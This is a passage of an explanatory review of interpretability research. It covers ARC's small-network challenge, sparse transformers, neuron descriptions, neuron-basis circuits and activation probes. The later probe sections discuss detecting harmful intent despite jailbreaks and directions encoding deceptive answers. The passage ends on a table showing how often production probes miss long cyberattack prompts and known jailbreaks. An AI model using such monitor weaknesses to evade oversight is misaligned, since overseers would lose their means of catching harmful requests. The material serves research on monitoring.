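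ARC judges such an estimate against sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. The estimate should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This test is demanding for a small network because each run takes so little computation. One run of the 432-parameter network takes just under 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can finish 10,000 runs almost instantly, which is enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

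The networks ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a few neurons as a memory h. For each new number x, the network updates its memory:

h ← ReLU(Wh + vx)

W is a learned matrix and v is a learned vector. After the last number, another matrix turns the memory into a score for each position.

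The smallest of these networks has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and only has to pick the position of the smaller one. ARC worked out a perfect version by hand, in which one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, and each is otherwise zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position. The trained network does nearly the same. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the possible inputs divide into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the network's two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a narrow range of inputs where the two numbers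 are almost equal. The width of that range gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. Here the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them come to 14 bits, and the comparison of coefficients in four wedges adds 4. In each of two wedges, two coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹, an 11-bit coincidence, which brings the total to 40 bits. ARC compares this total with how far training had to narrow down the possible weights to find such a good network, and considers the two plausibly equal. If they are, nothing about the network's success remains surprising.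 The comparison is weak, though, because ARC's figure for the narrowing is a rough guess.

By the same accounting, listing every case does not count as understanding in a larger network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the list would soon take more bits than the weights.

The 32-parameter network has four neurons and three inputs, and gets 98.5% of answers right. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region separately. Its estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than for the smaller one.

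The next network to receive a serious effort has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could make sense of five neurons. Two of them together track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous step, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two compute a similar gap but leave one earlier number out of the maximum, which helps because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The 11 neurons ARC could not make sense of have many more connections, and the small errors in the description grow as the computations become more complex.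 ARC has no estimate for this network that competes with sampling, and says that one would be a major research breakthrough.

ARC has therefore set this as a public challenge. A successful method must match sampling on average over many versions of the network, so that nobody wins by luck. An easy way to make these versions is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially. Two people soon published partial accounts. One found that four neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The other found that the memory follows a spiral as the sequence goes on, and that the network reads positions from the angle. Neither had turned their findings into the estimate ARC asked for. Hilton (2026) still described the models as uninterpreted in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*,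 a talk on 31 August 2026, and no human or AI agent appears to have published a solution since.

ARC has made more progress on a related problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, also from 2026, describes estimates that clearly beat sampling for MLPs with many neurons per layer and random weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. Random networks have learned nothing, and ARC is still working on extending the method to trained ones. It has also launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve the method, and at least one entrant has had language models do almost all of the research.

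ARC has an interest in claiming underinvestment, since it wants others to work on its problems. It also doesn't blame SAEs, and says the likely cause is confusion about what a full explanation would be. Still, the evidence is hard to dismiss, because after years of work on models with billions of parameters, no one can meet this standard for a network whose weights would fit on a single page. The remedy may not be a return to the older method, though. ARC regards its hand analysis of the small networks as a warm-up and is looking for an algorithm that produces estimates automatically. It doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for this, because a person may not need to understand the result.

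### Training a model to be simple

OpenAI returned to this approach more directly in November 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes language models trained to have few connections. Leo Gao had also been the first author of the paper on GPT-4's SAE, so a laboratory that had invested heavily in SAEs was trying something else. Gao and colleagues objected that circuits built from an SAE's latents may partly reflect the SAE instead of the model, and they preferred to make the model itself easier to read.

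Their training rule keeps the largest weights in every matrix after each update and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually lowers the number it keeps, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well overall. When the team removed only the circuit, performance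 on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits made of SAE latents needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections, although those circuits described dense models and different tasks.

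Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the team predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These three tasks are the best cases, since the team chose them for close study because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of work. The explanation of the bracket circuit ignores hundreds of connections to the rest of the model, and some parts still respond to several unrelated things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, is more encouraging. It found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have explanations of their own, which is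 not true of dense models.

The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse, though a larger model can make up for this. The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

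They are therefore also trying to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with learned maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Parameter decomposition has a related goal, but it splits up the weights of an existing model instead of training a new one.

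### Whether small models say anything about large ones

The usual objection to this work is that its results do not transfer. Tan thought knowing how a model does modular addition was cool only insofar as the insights and techniques carry over to questions about a powerful system's goals and beliefs. The research itself gives this objection some support. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that their progress measures applied to one task. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name. "The Clock and the Pizza" showed that an explanation may not transfer even between two networks of the same size that do the same task.

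These are good reasons not to treat the circuits in small models as facts about large ones. They are weaker reasons not to use small models to test methods. ARC argues for this second use on the grounds that a large language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should be able to explain a network that does nothing else. This argument applies only to people who want a complete explanation, which Tan had given up on. It also assumes that smaller networks are easier to explain, which is not always true. ARC's estimates work best on wide networks, probably because the average behaviour of many random neurons is easier to predict than that of sixteen trained ones.

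There is a little evidence that some findings carry over to dense models. The team predicted the failure on long lists from a sparse model and then found it in dense ones, though those were small too. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project a very ambitious bet and accepts that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. The team would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 to see whether the same kinds of circuit keep appearing at larger scales. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a worse possibility, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

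## Describing models neuron by neuron

Nobody can yet fully explain a model the size of GPT-2, but writing a short description of each of its neurons is a more modest goal. By 2023 many researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to describe, because most are polysemantic and no short description fits them. Others kept using neurons for practical reasons. Neurons are already part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training a second network, and together they determine an MLP's output exactly, with no reconstruction error. They also exist at every stage of training, whereas an SAE may need retraining as the model changes.

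Researchers had been interpreting neurons by hand for years. Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016, which found neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. But GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. One expert in a later study took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace describing them all would take about nine working years.

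### Letting one model describe another

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They collected the passages of text that activated the neuron most strongly, showed GPT-4 some of them with the neuron's activation beside every token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Cunningham and colleagues later applied the same procedure to SAE latents.

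GPT-4 simulated the neuron by using the explanation to guess its activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing the real values. The explanation's score was based on how well these guesses correlated with the real activations. A perfect correlation scored 1, and a useless explanation scored about 0.

Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and that the method worked less well on larger models. It also noted that even a high-scoring explanation describes only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

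*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which Potts co-wrote, tested these explanations more strictly. If a neuron stands for a concept, it should fire on all texts that mention the concept and no others, and changing its activation should change how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates in predicting which texts activate a neuron, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

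Six of the OpenAI paper's ten authors later co-wrote the 2024 paper on GPT-4's SAE. Their method for describing neurons outlasted the interest in neurons because SAE latents need descriptions too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to SAEs on a much larger scale than Cunningham and colleagues had.

### Neurons that recur from model to model

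Another way to find meaningful neurons is to look for ones that different models share. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they got using random mixtures of a layer's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the remaining correlation, averaged across the four comparisons, was above 0.5.

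Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter and to words that begin with it, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. Others were easier to describe by their effect on the model. One made it less likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050, and some switched attention heads on or off. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and tend to persist, and that ablating them changes the model's predictions.

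A small minority of neurons are therefore good units of analysis as they are. The study is less informative about the rest, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one model and no counterpart in another.

### Every neuron in Llama 3.1

Transluce took up automatic description at the height of the enthusiasm for SAEs. In October 2024 Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Its neurons are more complicated than GPT-2's, because each one multiplies two numbers:

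a = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

Here z is the vector that enters the MLP, g and u are learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can mean different things, so the team described them separately. One neuron had its lowest values on text about the Pacific Northwest and its highest on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast".

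The main improvement was to write 25 descriptions for each neuron and sign and keep the one with the highest score. In the team's example of five descriptions for one neuron, "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. GPT-4 would have been too expensive for so much scoring, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model as the simulator. The team tested each description on 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, which penalise descriptions vague enough to fit anything. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

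A human expert also described 100 of the neurons, and could revise each description to improve its score. On new text, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automatic ones 0.61. The simulator may have scored the automatic ones too highly, since its training data came from a similar system, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.34 for the expert and 0.38 for the automatic descriptions. The automatic descriptions are about as good as an expert's, but the scores depend heavily on the simulator. For this reason, and because the models and texts differed, 0.61 is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.151.

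The descriptions also cover only the text on which a neuron is most active. Choi and colleagues found that a neuron can affect an answer at much lower activations, where its description may not apply. For instance, some neurons that their system labelled as biblical were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### A weak baseline

A list of descriptions does not show which neurons produce a given behaviour. Circuits are supposed to, and the evidence on circuits seemed to favour SAEs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 SAE latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

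However, a footnote in the paper defines a neuron as any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a function like ReLU acts on it. The team trained its SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs, and compared them with the coordinates of those vectors. The word "neuron" usually refers to a coordinate in the middle of an MLP, and the comparison included none of these.

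The difference between neurons and output coordinates matters because the matrix at the end of the MLP, called the down-projection, mixes all the neurons together. Suppose the output has four coordinates and only one neuron contributes, adding a multiple of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A circuit then needs one part if it is made of neurons and four if it is made of output coordinates. In a real model, one neuron's contribution can be spread over thousands of coordinates.

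In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test with both kinds of unit. The team, from Transluce and Stanford, used Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the chat model that Transluce had described. The test uses pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The model should choose "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and "do" over "does" after "The athletes that the managers like". The team used 300 pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 new ones to test it.

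The measure of performance, m, is the score the model gives the right verb minus the score it gives the other form. Let m(M) be its value for the full model, and m(∅) its value when every part under study is fixed at its average activation. For a circuit C, m(C) is the value when only the parts outside the circuit are fixed at their averages, and m(C̄) is the value when only the parts inside it are. Two ratios, with m averaged over the test sentences, then describe how good the circuit is:

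Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1, a circuit that scores 4.6 alone has a faithfulness of 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the model scores 1.4 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Measuring completeness helps detect circuits with backups elsewhere in the model, like the spare name movers in GPT-2 small.

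Circuits made of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Circuits made of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller, but using true neurons closed most of the gap.

### Finding the neurons that matter

The rest of the gap came from the way researchers choose a circuit's parts. Patching each neuron in turn and rerunning the model would measure each neuron's effect directly, but this takes far too many runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which m changes when the neuron's activation v changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by Δv, the difference between its activations on the two sentences, estimates how much patching the neuron would change m.

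This is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same all the way from one activation to the other. Integrated Gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, averages the gradient over several points along the way:

score(v) = Δv × (average of ∂m/∂v at n points between the two activations)

Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes, and the estimate can still be noisy in deep models. They got better results with relevance patching, or RelP, which needs one pass:

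score(v) = Δv × (∂m/∂v in a simplified copy of the model)

In the copy, some quantities that normally vary with the input stay fixed at their values for the sentence in question. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, σ(x) is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, where the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives x no credit, although setting x to zero would change the output by 0.28. RelP treats 0.22 as a constant and gives x credit for the full −0.28. It also fixes the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream before each module.

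RelP has one more rule, which halves the credit given to each factor in a product. If a neuron computes 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 for the 3 and 12 for the 4, or 24 in total. Halving both makes the credit add up to the output.

The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for explaining image classifiers. Working at the same time as Arora's team, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, including Nanda, developed the technique in *RelP* (2025). They used 100 pairs of sentences like the ones about Mary and John to measure how well such estimates match the results of actually patching each part. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention.

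With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it mattered. RelP did little to shrink the SAE circuits, so the two kinds of circuit were about equally small. The general pattern also held for single sentences instead of pairs. In two Gemma 2 models, where the team used Integrated Gradients, circuits of true neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and nearly as small as SAE circuits.

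Better attribution alone would not have been enough. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to Pythia-70M, following Marks and colleagues' setup, and still needed about 1,500 "neurons" to explain half of the performance. Differences between the models could explain some of the gap with Llama, since Arora and colleagues suspect that newer MLP designs favour sparse activations, but they can't explain the hundredfold difference between neurons and MLP outputs within Llama.

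The 2024 comparison established that SAE latents are better units than the raw coordinates of the same vectors. Taking it as evidence about neurons was a mistake, and made the advantage of SAEs look much larger than it was. Arora and colleagues add that later work, including Anthropic's attribution graphs, also left out a direct comparison with neurons chosen by gradients. If anything, the new test favored SAEs, because it allowed SAE circuits to include the reconstruction error, and Marks and colleagues had found that removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

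The result covers simple grammar and the public SAEs for three models. The agreement test did not include transcoders, which Anthropic used for its own circuits, so it does not show that neurons would match them too.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then tried a question that Anthropic had studied with transcoders, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, a model has to connect Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. The team used RelP to trace the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost every input.

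Out of 257 neurons, the team used Transluce's descriptions to pick 23 that seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model. To test the groups, the team multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a fixed number. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", usually in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

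For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron also switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the model takes the two steps separately and that some neurons play a recognisable part in them. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the team chose 23 neurons by hand for their clear descriptions and left the other 234 out of its explanation.

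### Small circuits with mixed neurons

A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, because its size shows only that few neurons matter for one task, and those neurons may do other things elsewhere. Arora and colleagues' examples include several. One of the most important neurons for verb agreement is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has to do with words ending in "un".

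This does little harm in a test of short English sentences, because the other meanings never come up. It could do more harm if someone used the circuit to monitor or edit a model that reads all kinds of text. SAEs may still have an advantage here. Crowdworkers rated latents as easier to interpret for Marks and colleagues, but they were comparing them with the weak version of neurons. Bricken and colleagues had used true MLP neurons in their one-layer model, and a blinded rater also found the latents much clearer.

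Some neurons may look polysemantic only because their descriptions are based on the surrounding text and miss the neurons' effect on the output. Arora and colleagues had Llama add pairs of numbers below 100, and found neurons that contributed almost only when the answer ended in a particular digit. When a sum ending in 7 was compared with one that didn't, the neuron for 7 contributed more to the sum ending in 7 99% of the time. Its automatic description is about years in texts on US presidents, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. In both years the neuron fires just before the final 7, so it may make 7 more likely as the next digit.

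Size is also a problem. To reach just over 80% faithfulness when pruning connections as well as neurons, the team had to keep about 100,000 connections, far more than anyone could read. The sparse models OpenAI trained can do a simple task with nine connections.

The same team tried to address both problems in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that sorts a circuit's neurons into groups and describes each group automatically. For every neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then write separate descriptions of what activates each group and how the group affects the output.

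On the state-capital questions, these descriptions predicted causes about as well as human ones (average scores of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted effects better (0.81 against 0.65). The team also showed why the older descriptions so often fell short. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight tokens before the point where a neuron fired explained its activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the causes lay further back in the text, where a person or language model looking at the highlighted words would not notice them.

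## Supervised probes on activations

To probe a model, researchers choose a property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, and look for it in the activations. Neuron description starts instead with a part of the model and looks for its meaning. Each probe needs labelled examples and covers a single property, but anyone can check its answers against the labels.

### How a linear probe works

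Researchers run the model on examples with and without the property and record an activation x for each, often from a layer near the middle. A linear probe turns the activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here w is a direction in activation space and b is an offset that sets the threshold. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, to make this loss small on average:

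−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The probe is an ordinary logistic regression with activations as its input. The label y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others.

A simpler variant involves no fitting. It takes the average activation of each class, μ₊ and μ₋, and uses the difference between them as the direction:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also gives a corrected version, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations vary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot anyway.

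Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Two harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones at (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), and this probe uses only the first coordinate. With the threshold halfway between the averages, at 2, it misclassifies the harmful prompt at (1, 0) and the harmless one at (3, 3), because both classes are stretched along a diagonal. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The harmful prompts then score 1 and 1, the harmless ones score −2 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The corrected difference of means gives (5, −6), which is almost the same direction and also separates them.

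A prompt has an activation for every token, so researchers also have to choose which ones to give the probe, usually the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, they use the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

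### What a successful probe shows

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies of word vectors in 2015. According to Barez and colleagues, it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found they could read parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties from a network's activations. Researchers then began to argue about what these results meant.

One worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. A probe can do the control task only by memorising each word's label. They called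 the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP is 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have gained this by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second, so accuracy alone does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better. Such results favour linear probes, though Belinkov notes that other researchers wanted the most complex probe possible, because it best estimates how much information the activations contain.

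A harder problem is that a model may contain information without using it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could sometimes still read it from the trained network. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to interfere with the information about it inside the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this by erasing information about parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a Google language model, and observing how its word predictions changed. The paper found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model relied on the information.

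The simplest way to erase a property is to subtract each activation's component along the probe's direction. In the two-dimensional example, removing (1, −1) moves all four prompts onto the diagonal in the order harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, so a threshold can no longer separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In a real model, one removal is seldom enough. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly removed directions that encoded deceptive answers and found about 20 of them in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion.

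These objections are serious for anyone who uses a probe to explain how a model works. They matter less for a monitor, which has to raise alarms at the right times and may use information that the model ignores to do so. But a monitor that relies on something that only correlated with the property in its training data will fail when that correlation no longer holds. This has been the main difficulty with probes in practice.

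### Two comparisons with sparse autoencoders

SAEs seemed to offer a solution, because if latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few well-chosen latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of coordinates. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better on one biology dataset. Two studies in early 2025 tested the idea more thoroughly.

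*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The team used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and ran logistic regression on those. The competing methods worked on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations to a few dimensions, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small MLP.

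The team tested whether SAE probes would add anything for someone who already had these five methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. This procedure avoids the mistake of training many SAE probes, keeping whichever does best on the test data, and crediting SAEs with what was partly luck.

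With plenty of clean data, SAE probes were the chosen method for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having them available made the average result slightly worse. The team had expected this, so they also created four difficult conditions in which they thought SAEs might help:

- *Scarce data*: as few as two training examples.
- *Class imbalance*: as few as 5% of the examples in one class.
- *Label noise*: up to half of the labels flipped.
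- *Covariate shift*: test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for instance because they were in another language.

Validation data is unreliable when the labels are wrong or the test prompts are different, so in the last two conditions the team compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in the first three conditions and often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

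For a while, one result looked better for SAEs. These probes had read only the last token, and SAE probes beat the other methods on just 2.2% of datasets. When the team followed Anthropic and took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the SAE probes now had the whole prompt to work with and their competitors did not. Anthropic had tried to make its own comparison fair by also taking the highest value of each raw coordinate, but raw coordinates are a weak baseline here, as they were for SAE circuits. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns which tokens to read:

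score = Σₜ αₜ (v · xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The learned vector q determines each token's weight αₜ, and the probe measures activations along the direction v. When this attention probe was included among the alternatives, the share of datasets on which SAEs performed best fell to 8.7%.

The study used one layer of Gemma for every task, which may disadvantage SAE probes more than dense ones, because if that layer has no latent for a concept, a dense probe can still combine many weak signals. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might offer only a small advantage in probing. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence against using SAEs as classifiers than against using them to explore a model.

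In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that examined a single task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They labelled a harmful request as harmful even if it came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. They also turned some requests into harmless ones that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They then tested the probes out of distribution on another 3,850 examples, with requests from other datasets, jailbreaks not seen in training, and new harmless tasks such as repeating the request in capitals.

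The dense linear probe, which reads the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on the best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

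The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes had an AUROC about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations in distribution, and 0.048 lower out of distribution. The reconstructions therefore left out information that the probes hardly needed on the original data but that helped when the prompts changed. It is unclear whether better SAEs would fix this. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, but also that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

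SAEs did help with one task, finding flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team rechecked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. The dense probe's excellent score therefore owes something to the SAE, because without the correction the probe could also have learned to detect question marks.

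Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE latent seemed to fire on bad grammar but often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI text usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space. SAEs were a convenient way to find these flaws, but the team later found both with ordinary probes too, the second by running the probe on millions of tokens of other text to see what activated it.

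### Probes on live traffic

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe did, and expected that such probes could already monitor the most advanced models cheaply. Several of them then helped build such a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which can double the cost of running the service. A probe uses activations that the first model computes anyway, and the team's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier.

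The difficulty was distribution shift. The team trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but people send Gemini entire code repositories. The table shows the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The weighted error counts flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack, because attacks are rare.

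| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
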